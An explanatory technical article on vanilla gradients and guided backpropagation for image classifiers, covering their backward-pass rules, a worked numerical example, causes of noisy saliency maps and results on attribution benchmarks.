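# Vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation: what pixel-level gradient maps show and how they score on attribution benchmarks

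## What vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation compute

Vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation are two methods for explaining the output of an image classifier. For a trained neural network, an image and a class (say "dog"), each method produces an attribution map, which gives every pixel a score for its part in the network's output for that class. Both methods need only one backward pass through the network, so the maps take little compute. Vanilla gradients date from 2013 and guided backpropagation from 2014. Vanilla gradient maps often look like noise, guided backpropagation maps tend to show the outlines of whatever is in the image, and many benchmarks rank both methods below those that score whole regions. The two methods compute different things, so their pixel scores have different meanings, which matters when interpreting the benchmarks.

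### The classifier and its backward pass

These networks are convolutional, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, represented as three arrays of numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values under it by its weights and adds up the products. This operation is a convolution, and the array of sums from one filter is a feature map. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative number with zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Max-pooling shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After five convolutional layers, the network has 256 maps of 6 by 6 positions, and fully connected layers turn these 9,216 numbers into one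 score per class.

That score, before any further processing, is the logit $S_c$ of class $c$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Attribution methods usually explain the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reason while working on a related technique, the synthesis of an image that maximises a class score: one can push up the probability of a class by pushing down the scores of the others. The derivative of the probability makes the problem visible:

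$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

A pixel that has no effect on the dog logit can still get a nonzero score here if it changes the cat logit. When the network is nearly certain, so that $P_c$ is close to 1, the expression shrinks towards zero.

The vanilla gradient is the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel value. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where the size of a weight plainly tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

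$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the vanilla gradient. They also interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, but nothing in the derivation guarantees it.

Software computes $w$ with the chain rule. It starts with 1 at the chosen logit and works backwards one layer at a time, so that the signal reaching each unit is the derivative of the logit with respect to that unit. This is the same backward pass used in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pass continues to the pixels. At a convolution, the signal passes back through the flipped filter. If $X_{n+1} = X_n \star K_n$, then $R_n = R_{n+1} \star \hat{K}_n$, where $R$ is the backward signal and $\hat{K}_n$ is the flipped filter. At a max-pooling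 layer, the whole signal goes to the position that held the maximum. At a ReLU, the signal passes only if the ReLU's input was positive.

In a network built from convolutions, ReLUs, max-pooling and fully connected layers, the image determines which ReLUs are active and which positions max-pooling selects. The remaining operations are multiplication and addition, so the linear approximation above is exact until a ReLU switches on or off or max-pooling selects a different position.

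### Three rules at a ReLU

Guided backpropagation changes only how this procedure treats the ReLU. It grew out of the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus used for a different purpose, to see which pattern in an image excites a given unit deep inside a network. The deconvnet takes one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and runs the layers in reverse. It puts values back at the positions where the maxima had been (the recorded positions are called "switches"), applies a ReLU, and filters with the flipped filters. The reverse pass includes a ReLU because feature maps in the forward pass are never negative, so their reconstructions should not be negative either.

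Simonyan and colleagues noticed that the deconvnet differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Backpropagation passes the signal back through a ReLU if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes it back if the signal itself is positive.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network that replaced max-pooling with strided convolutions. This removed the pooling switches, and without them the deconvnet failed to give sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. They therefore combined the ReLU rules of backpropagation and the deconvnet, passing the signal back only where both the forward input and the backward signal were positive. They called this guided backpropagation because the sign of the signal from the higher layers adds guidance to the usual backward pass.

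Let $X$ be the ReLU's input in the forward pass, let $R$ be the signal passed back from the layer above, and let $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Signal sent further down | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(X > 0)$ | the unit was active |
| Deconvolution | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0)$ | the signal is positive |
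| Guided backpropagation | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(X > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0)$ | both |

Only the first row is a derivative. Springenberg and colleagues wrote that the other two give "an imputed version" of a gradient. They wanted to block negative signals because those belong to neurons that reduce the activation under study. They used the method, like the deconvnet before it, to visualise what a high-level unit responds to. Applying it to a class logit to explain a decision is a different use, and there the missing negative signals are a loss. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to identify negative influence as a clear drawback of both modified rules.

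The same review describes RectGrad, a later, related method that passes the signal only where the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, RectGrad is equivalent to guided backpropagation.

### A worked example

A network with two inputs and three hidden units is enough to pull the three rules apart. Take

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

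$$S = h_1 - 2h_2 + 3h_3$$

and the input $(3, 1)$. The numbers entering the three ReLUs are 2, 4 and −2. The third unit is therefore off, and the score is $2 - 8 + 0 = -6$.

Now the backward pass. The derivatives of $S$ with respect to $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are 1, −2 and 3, and these are the signals that reach the ReLUs from above. What comes out below depends on the rule:

| Unit | Number entering the ReLU | Signal from above | Vanilla | Deconvolution | Guided |
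|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last step carries these signals to the inputs through the first-layer weights, which are $(1, -1)$ for $h_1$, $(1, 1)$ for $h_2$ and $(-1, 1)$ for $h_3$:

- Vanilla gradient: $1\cdot(1,-1) - 2\cdot(1,1) = (-1, -3)$
- Deconvolution: $1\cdot(1,-1) + 3\cdot(-1,1) = (-2, 2)$
- Guided backpropagation: $1\cdot(1,-1) = (1, -1)$

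Raising $x_1$ from 3 to 3.1 changes the output from −6 to −6.1, and raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 instead changes it to −6.3. The slopes are therefore −1 and −3, which match the vanilla gradient. Guided backpropagation gives $x_1$ a positive attribution even though raising $x_1$ lowers the output. Deconvolution gets the sign of $x_2$ wrong, and part of its result comes from $h_3$, a unit that contributes nothing for this input.

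The guided result, $(1, -1)$, is the exact gradient of $h_1$ alone, the only active unit that counts in favour of the score. It correctly shows which change would strengthen the active evidence for this class, but it is wrong about which change would raise the score, because guided backpropagation drops the evidence against the class from the sum. The map still contains a negative number because the rule removes negative signals only at ReLUs, and there is no ReLU between the first layer's weights and the pixels.

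In a deeper network, guided backpropagation filters the signal at every layer and keeps only the paths on which it stays positive at every ReLU. This can remove contributions that help the class, so "only the positive contributions" is a loose description of what the method keeps. Suppose a pixel excites unit A, A inhibits unit B, and B lowers the class score. The pixel then raises the class score by reducing B's activation. But the signal at B is negative, so guided backpropagation drops it, and the pixel's contribution along that path is left out of the map.

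There is a further oddity. For any number $z$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. One can use this to rebuild $h_2$ as a direct connection plus a different ReLU:

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 2\big[(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)\big] + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

This network gives the same output as the first for every input, and its vanilla gradient at $(3, 1)$ is again $(-1, -3)$. But the −2 now passes through a direct connection with no ReLU to zero it, so guided backpropagation also gives $(1,-1) - 2\cdot(1,1) = (-1,-3)$, instead of the $(1, -1)$ it gave before. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) formally requires attributions to depend on the function and not on how a network implements it. The vanilla gradient satisfies this requirement, called implementation invariance, but guided backpropagation does not.

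### Sensitivity and attribution

The vanilla gradient in the example is a correct derivative, but it may answer the user's question poorly. A derivative measures sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change in a pixel would change the score. Someone who asks why the network predicted "dog" usually wants attribution in the strict sense, which is how much each pixel contributed to the current output. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines the goal in this strict sense. Each feature's score should reflect its contribution to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, the difference between the output for the image and the output for an uninformative baseline such as a black image. The literature calls the output of both kinds of method an attribution map, which makes the two easy to confuse.

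An input can account for the whole score and still have a zero gradient. Suppose a model has a single input $x$ and the score $S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The score is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, and only $x$ could have produced the difference. But the derivative at $x = 2$ is zero, because the function is flat from $x = 1$ onwards. This is called saturation, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe it as a feature having a strong effect globally but a small derivative locally. An image with overwhelming evidence of a dog could give small gradients on the dog for this reason.

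The simplest step from sensitivity towards attribution is Input×Gradient, which multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, Input×Gradient gives the exact contribution of input $i$ to the score. In the worked example, the products are $3 \cdot (-1) = -3$ and $1 \cdot (-3) = -3$, which add up to the score of −6. A method satisfies completeness if its attributions add up to the output, or to the difference from a baseline output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that Input×Gradient does so only when the model is linear. That is a little too strict, because the example network is not linear and its products still add up to the score. They do so because the network has no bias terms, the constants that most networks add before each ReLU. With biases, the products generally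 miss part of the score. Input×Gradient also doesn't fix saturation, because the product is zero wherever the gradient is zero.

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by looking at more than one point. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

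For the saturated function with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives 1, the full difference in output. Completeness holds in general because adding up the terms amounts to integrating the slope of the score along the path. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps according to Sarpong and Commey, and each step requires a backward pass.

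The drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline. In the worked example, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives attributions of $(-3, -3)$. With a baseline of $(1, 3)$, the path crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$ halfway, where $h_3$ switches off and $h_1$ switches on. The gradient is $(-5, 1)$ before the crossing and $(-1, -3)$ after it, so the average is $(-3, -1)$ and the attributions are $(-6, 2)$. They sum to −4, the difference between the score of −6 at the image and −2 at the baseline. Both results are correct, but they compare the image with different baselines.

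Occlusion does without derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class for each position. Current definitions mostly use the drop in the class score. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ covered, then

$$\phi_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus p})$$

Setting $x_1$ to zero in the worked example changes the score from −6 to 1, and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it from −6 to −3. The occlusion scores are therefore −7 and −3. Occlusion scores need not sum to the output, and here they sum to −10 rather than −6.

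| Method, at input (3, 1) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | −1 | −3 |
| Deconvolution | −2 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | −1 |
| Input×Gradient | −3 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | −3 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 3) | −6 | 2 |
| Occlusion with zeros | −7 | −3 |

In absolute value, the vanilla gradient for $x_2$ is three times that for $x_1$, while the occlusion score for $x_1$ is more than twice that for $x_2$. Both results are correct. Removing $x_1$ is a large change that activates $h_3$, and the derivative at $(3, 1)$ contains no information about that activation. A test that removes pixels and compares the scores with the effect will tend to favour methods that also remove pixels, which affects how to interpret the benchmark tables.

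SmoothGrad sits between the two ideas. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This still measures sensitivity, but averaged over a neighbourhood instead of at a single point. In the worked example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves the input across $x_1 = x_2$ about 8 per cent of the time, and the average gradient shifts from $(-1, -3)$ to roughly $(-1.3, -2.7)$. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well on ImageNet photographs, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They proposed the method because gradients can fluctuate sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart, which is one of several possible causes of noisy maps.

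The word "sensitivity" can mislead readers of these papers because it has two meanings. In the everyday sense, the vanilla gradient is the simplest measure of sensitivity. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses Sensitivity as the name for the requirement that a feature get a non-zero score if an image and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The vanilla gradient fails this requirement, as the saturated function shows.

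### From signed numbers to a heatmap

For a colour image, all the gradient methods above return three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel. A heatmap shows only one number per pixel, so the three have to be reduced to one, and researchers do this in different ways. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, mention both the average and the largest absolute value as options, and use the average in their own benchmark.

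The choice can reverse the ranking of two pixels, such as one with derivatives $(0.5, -0.4, -0.1)$ for red, green and blue and another with $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$.

| Conversion | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 0.6 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The signed sum makes the first pixel irrelevant, while the other two conversions make it the more important one. A signed sum measures how the model's output responds when all three channels rise together, which makes the pixel brighter. The output doesn't respond to the first pixel's brightness, but it responds strongly to a shift in its colour. Absolute values capture the size of the response to each channel but discard its direction.

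Whether the gradient's sign is worth keeping depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are always white on black. In photographs, the sign depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, but this is a judgement about how the maps look. A benchmark that adds up scores inside a region gets quite different totals from signed and absolute maps, since neighbouring pixels can cancel in a signed map.

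The same issue arises in SmoothGrad, whose original formula averages signed gradients over noisy copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey write the formula with absolute values instead. They note that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, and that taking absolute values loses this property. If the derivative at a pixel is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of absolute values is 1. Two implementations called SmoothGrad can therefore rank pixels differently.

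Some smaller choices also affect the map. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and on a linear colour scale they can leave everything else almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Capping changes only the display, unless a benchmark uses the capped map. Multiplying the gradients by the input changes the content of the map. A sharp black-and-white edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even if the gradients contain no edge. A pixel with the value zero also scores zero, however the network uses it. If zero means black, a black ball always scores zero. Many pipelines first subtract the data set's average colour from every image, so pixels of that colour score zero instead.

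### Why a 7×7 grid counts as coarse

Vanilla gradients, guided backpropagation, Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are all fine-grained, as they score each pixel separately. Grad-CAM, the method that most often serves as their rival, stops the backward pass much earlier. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients that flow into the final convolutional layer to produce what the paper itself calls "a coarse localization map". Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer, with $Z$ positions. Grad-CAM first averages the derivative of the logit over each map and then uses the averages as weights:

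$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The averaging discards all information about where in a map the derivative was large. The spatial pattern of the result comes from the activations $A^k$, so the method highlights places where features that favour the class are present. Like guided backpropagation, it discards negative values, but only once, at the end, after summing the evidence for and against the class.

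The result has as many positions as the last convolutional layer. ResNet50, a 50-layer network that attribution benchmarks often use, halves the width and height of the image five times, from 224 to 7. Its Grad-CAM map therefore has 49 values, while a fine-grained map has 50,176. Each of the 49 values corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels but depends on a wider area, because every 3-by-3 convolution combines neighbouring positions. To lay the map over the photograph, software stretches it to full size by interpolation. This produces the smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM pictures but adds no detail. The map can show that a dog is in the left half of an image, but it can't trace the dog's ear. Any difference between the scores of two pixels in the same square comes only from interpolation.

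Occlusion is coarse for a different reason, which is that its resolution depends on the patch. Moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 32 pixels also gives 49 scores for an image of this size. Smaller patches give more detail but need more forward passes, up to 50,176 for single pixels. Very small patches also remove very little information while the surrounding pixels are intact, as Gevaert and colleagues remark about removing single pixels in general.

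Guided Grad-CAM combines the two kinds of map by multiplying the stretched Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, with the map from guided backpropagation. The coarse Grad-CAM map determines which part of the image shows up, and the finer guided backpropagation map supplies the detail within it.

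## Why vanilla gradient maps look noisy

In a vanilla gradient map of a photograph, bright pixels are usually scattered over the whole frame, somewhat more densely on the object than on the background. Smilkov and colleagues call the map's match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". Some proposed causes involve the shape of the function that a ReLU network computes, others involve particular layers, and one is the choice of the logit as the number to explain. More than one of these causes can apply at once, and the tests behind them differ a lot in quality.

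### Gradients that jump between similar images

The score of a ReLU network is exactly linear in the pixels until a ReLU switches on or off. At that point the gradient jumps, but the score stays continuous.

The small network from the worked example has such a border at $x_1 = x_2$. At $(1.01, 1)$ its score is −4.01 and its gradient is $(-1, -3)$. At $(0.99, 1)$ the score is almost the same, −3.95, but the gradient is $(-5, 1)$, so the derivative for $x_2$ has changed sign. A large classifier has millions of ReLU outputs for a single photograph, so some border is always close.

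Smilkov and colleagues looked for these jumps in a real classifier, using one pixel of one photograph. They added random noise too faint for a person to see and followed the pixel's derivative along the straight line between the original and noisy versions. The classifier got every image on the line right, but the derivative changed considerably, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the map. They also found that adding noise to the training images gave cleaner maps, which fits the explanation because such training should make the function smoother. However, they judged these maps by eye, and they allow that averaging over noisy copies may sharpen maps for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

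Depth makes the jumps worse, at least in untrained networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated, an effect they call shattering.

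A short calculation shows where it comes from. In the backward pass, the signal at a unit is a sum over the $N$ units of the layer above, each multiplied by a random weight with variance $2/N$, and only active units contribute. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units are active for any one input, and that a quarter are active for both of two different inputs, as would happen if coin flips decided which units are active. Passing through one layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient, and the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs, by

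$$\frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{N} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{N}{4}\cdot\frac{2}{N} = \frac{1}{2}$$

So the gradient keeps its size, but its correlation between the two inputs halves at every layer, and after $L$ layers it is $2^{-L}$.

Skip connections slow this decay. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the backward signal bypasses the ReLU, which adds 1 to both factors. The variance then grows by a factor of 2 per layer and the covariance by 3/2, so the correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$. After ten layers, the correlation is about 0.06 with skip connections and 0.001 without them. In networks with skip connections, batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each layer to a standard range, slows the decay much further, to roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales what each layer adds to its skip connection. For 100 layers, the predicted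 correlation is 0.1 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$.

These theorems concern one derivative at two different inputs, whereas noise in a map is variation between neighbouring pixels of one image. The two are linked if the score stays the same when the whole picture moves by one pixel. The derivative at a given pixel of the moved picture then equals the derivative at the neighbouring pixel of the original, so a gradient that jumps between the two pictures also jumps across the map. The scores of real classifiers have this property only roughly. A bigger limitation is that the theory covers fully connected networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues report similar shattering in convolutional networks on real data, but they expect it to decrease during training and don't say by how much. Their work shows that depth can produce white-noise gradients and that skip connections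 counteract this, but it is still unknown how much of the noise in a trained classifier's map comes from shattering.

### Saturation

The saturated function from the first section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$ although $x$ produced the entire output.

This explains a dark spot where one would expect a bright one, but not bright spots elsewhere. For those, something else has to remain in the map. Add a second input with a weak effect:

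$$S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.01\,x_2$$

At $(2, 1)$ the score is 1.01, and $x_1$ accounts for nearly all of it, but the gradient is $(0, 0.01)$. Software that scales the heatmap to its largest value will show $x_2$ at full brightness and $x_1$ as black. Saturation can therefore make a map look noisy by removing the large gradients that would otherwise make the small ones look faint.

Such leftovers do exist in real classifiers. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) compares the size of the full gradient with the slope along the path that Integrated Gradients uses, in which an image brightens from black to its normal appearance. The slope measures how the score responds when all pixels brighten together. In the paper's example, the slope was close to zero for the last 70 per cent of the path, so the output had saturated. The gradient was still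 large there, but its parts pointed in directions unrelated to the brightening, and their effects on the slope cancelled out.

Saturation doesn't seem to be the main problem, because Integrated Gradients also collects gradients from before the function flattens, and it helps only a little. Kapishnikov and colleagues used human annotations to score how well maps separate pixels on the object from pixels off it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a ResNet on ImageNet photographs, the vanilla gradient scored 0.650 and Integrated Gradients 0.669. Even that difference might not come from fixing saturation, because Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the pixel values. Its maps still look speckled, which is why Kapishnikov and colleagues set out to improve it.

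### Max-pooling and strides

Convolutional networks downsample their feature maps several times, and each step leaves a pattern in the gradient during backpropagation. If a gradient of 4 reaches a 2-by-2 max-pooling window, the position that held the maximum receives 4 and the other three receive 0, whereas average pooling would give 1 to each.

A strided convolution, which moves its filter by more than one position at a time, has a similar effect regardless of what is in the image. Suppose a filter three positions wide moves along a row of inputs in steps of two, so that each filter position overlaps the next by one input. If all weights and all gradients from the layer above are 1, every second input receives a gradient of 2 and the ones between receive 1. In two dimensions, the inputs receive 1, 2 or 4, in a regular checkerboard. If the filter covers only a single position and moves in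 steps of two, three quarters of the inputs in a two-dimensional map receive no gradient.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured these patterns with a Fourier transform, which separates broad light and dark areas (low frequencies) from changes between neighboring pixels (high frequencies). Averaged over 1,000 images, maps from gradient methods had more high-frequency power than maps from methods that mask parts of the image, with Grad-CAM in between. To find where this power came from, they followed the gradient backwards through a version of ResNet50, layer by layer. High-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step and stayed roughly level between those steps.

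An untrained ResNet50 showed almost the same profile as the trained one, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing max-pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling greatly reduced the high-frequency power, although some remained. VGG16, an older network without skip connections, behaved similarly. Moving its max-pooling windows one position at a time instead of skipping positions also weakened the high frequencies, while increasing the step from two to four made little difference.

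This is the best-tested of the proposed causes, because Muzellec and colleagues changed the suspected layers and observed the effect. It explains the sharp alternation between neighbouring pixels, but not why gradients cover the sky or the grass as densely as the dog.

### The part of a logit that the probabilities leave open

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic problem. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde S_k = S_k + g$. The probabilities stay the same, because $e^g$ cancels:

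$$\tilde P_c = \frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input image to every class score before the softmax changes the vanilla gradient from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. The original and modified networks still make identical predictions with identical confidence on every image. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, the modified network's gradient map for a given image can show any pattern.

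For example, let the logits be $2x_1$ for "dog" and $x_1$ for "cat". The gradient of the dog logit is $(2, 0)$. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits changes the gradient to $(2, 10)$, so $x_2$ dominates the map. But the probability of "dog" is $1/(1 + e^{-x_1})$ in both cases, so $x_2$ doesn't affect it.

One can work out how much of a vanilla gradient is open to this kind of change. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and differentiating gives

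$$\nabla S_c = \nabla \log P_c + \nabla \log \sum_k e^{S_k}$$

The probabilities determine only the first term. The second term is the same for every class, and adding $g$ to every logit shifts it by $\nabla g$. When the network is nearly certain of its answer, $\log P_c$ is almost flat, so the first term is close to zero. In the example with $x_1 = 5$, the probability of "dog" is 0.993 and the first term is about $(0.007, 0)$, while the total gradient is $(2, 10)$. So for a confident prediction, nearly the whole vanilla gradient map comes from the second term, which the predicted probabilities don't determine.

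*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, without changing its output probabilities. The altered network's heatmaps based on logits highlight the upper left corner whatever the class of the image, while those based on probabilities don't change. These heatmaps come from the last convolutional layer, so coarse methods that use logits have the same weakness.

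The argument doesn't fully explain the noise. It proves that training on probabilities leaves part of the logits free, which means that part could be noisy, but it doesn't prove that the part is noisy. Srinivas and Fleuret instead ask why the gradients of ordinary networks have as much structure as they do. They answer that one can treat a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images of that class. The vanilla gradient then points towards images that are more typical of the class under this implicit density. If the density resembles that of real photographs, the gradient will show recognisable structure.

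To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with an extra term that pulls the implicit density towards the real one. They report that the gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and that pushing the density away from the real one had the opposite effect. The extra term lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent.

In practice, logits may still be the better choice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods perform very differently on logits and probabilities, and that they localise better with logits. The freedom that Srinivas and Fleuret describe is real, but ordinary training apparently doesn't make logit gradients arbitrary.

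### Irrelevant features, and whether the noise is faithful

Smilkov and colleagues also mention the simpler possibility that the maps are accurate and the network does rely on pixels scattered across the image.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues dispute this and propose a different cause. A ReLU blocks the gradient only where its input is negative. Convolutional filters respond to edges and textures wherever they occur, so grass behind a dog activates many units. In the backward pass, each of these units lets the gradient through in full, whether its activation is 0.01 or 10. The grass pixels therefore receive a gradient even if the network ultimately gives them almost no weight.

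Kim and colleagues tested vanilla gradient maps directly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values and trained a network on the result. The patch is useless for the task, and accuracy hardly changed. Yet the maps were consistently nonzero on the patch across test images. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps can be untruthful.

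The experiment doesn't quite support that. The gradient on the patch is still a correct derivative, so changing those pixels slightly would change the score. For their measurements, Kim and colleagues used the same patch in all images, so the network had never seen the patch vary, and training did not push its response to such variation towards zero. The test does show that the network can be sensitive to pixels that carry no information about the class. A gradient map shows this sensitivity correctly, but it will mislead a person who reads it as a list of reasons for the decision.

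A second experiment supports this reading. Kim and colleagues marked which positions belong to the object in 100 correctly classified images, then switched off activations inside the network in random order, either on the object or on the background. They recorded the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit. Adding $g$ to every logit would not change this gap. Switching off object activations reduced it much more than switching off background activations. Yet the feature maps looked about equally active on object and background, though Kim and colleagues judged this by eye and left measuring it to later work.

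Their remedy is RectGrad, the backward rule described earlier that stops the signal wherever activation times signal falls below a threshold. It removes most of the background from the maps. To test whether the remaining pixels matter more, they deleted the highest-scoring pixels from CIFAR-10 images, retrained the network, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also deleted the lowest-scoring pixels and measured the area above the curve. Lower is better on both measures.

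| Method | Deleting the highest-scoring pixels | Deleting the lowest-scoring pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.550 | 0.427 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

The vanilla gradient does no better than random scores in either column. RectGrad does best, but it also multiplies by the input, and in the first column Input×Gradient achieves nearly all the improvement without a threshold. Only the second column shows a clear benefit from blocking weak units. This fits the hypothesis, since the threshold should mainly help identify pixels that don't matter.

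### Filtering the gradient

If high frequencies in the gradient are an artefact, removing them should improve the map. Muzellec and colleagues built FORGrad on this idea. It removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient and passes the result to the attribution method in use. For each network and attribution method, they tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one with the best faithfulness score. In their example for Input×Gradient, the best cut-off was 10 on a scale where 224 means no filtering, so the filtered gradient keeps very little fine detail.

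Their faithfulness score is the difference between two tests. One inserts pixels into an empty image in order of attribution, and the other deletes them from the full image in the same order. A good map raises the class probability quickly in the first test and lowers it quickly in the second. The table gives scores before and after filtering, on images not used to choose the cut-off. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and RISE is a coarse method that covers the image with many random masks.

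| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.03 | – |
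| RISE | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

On ResNet50, filtering lifts the vanilla gradient most of the way to Grad-CAM. The gains aren't universal, since Integrated Gradients got worse on ConvNeXt.

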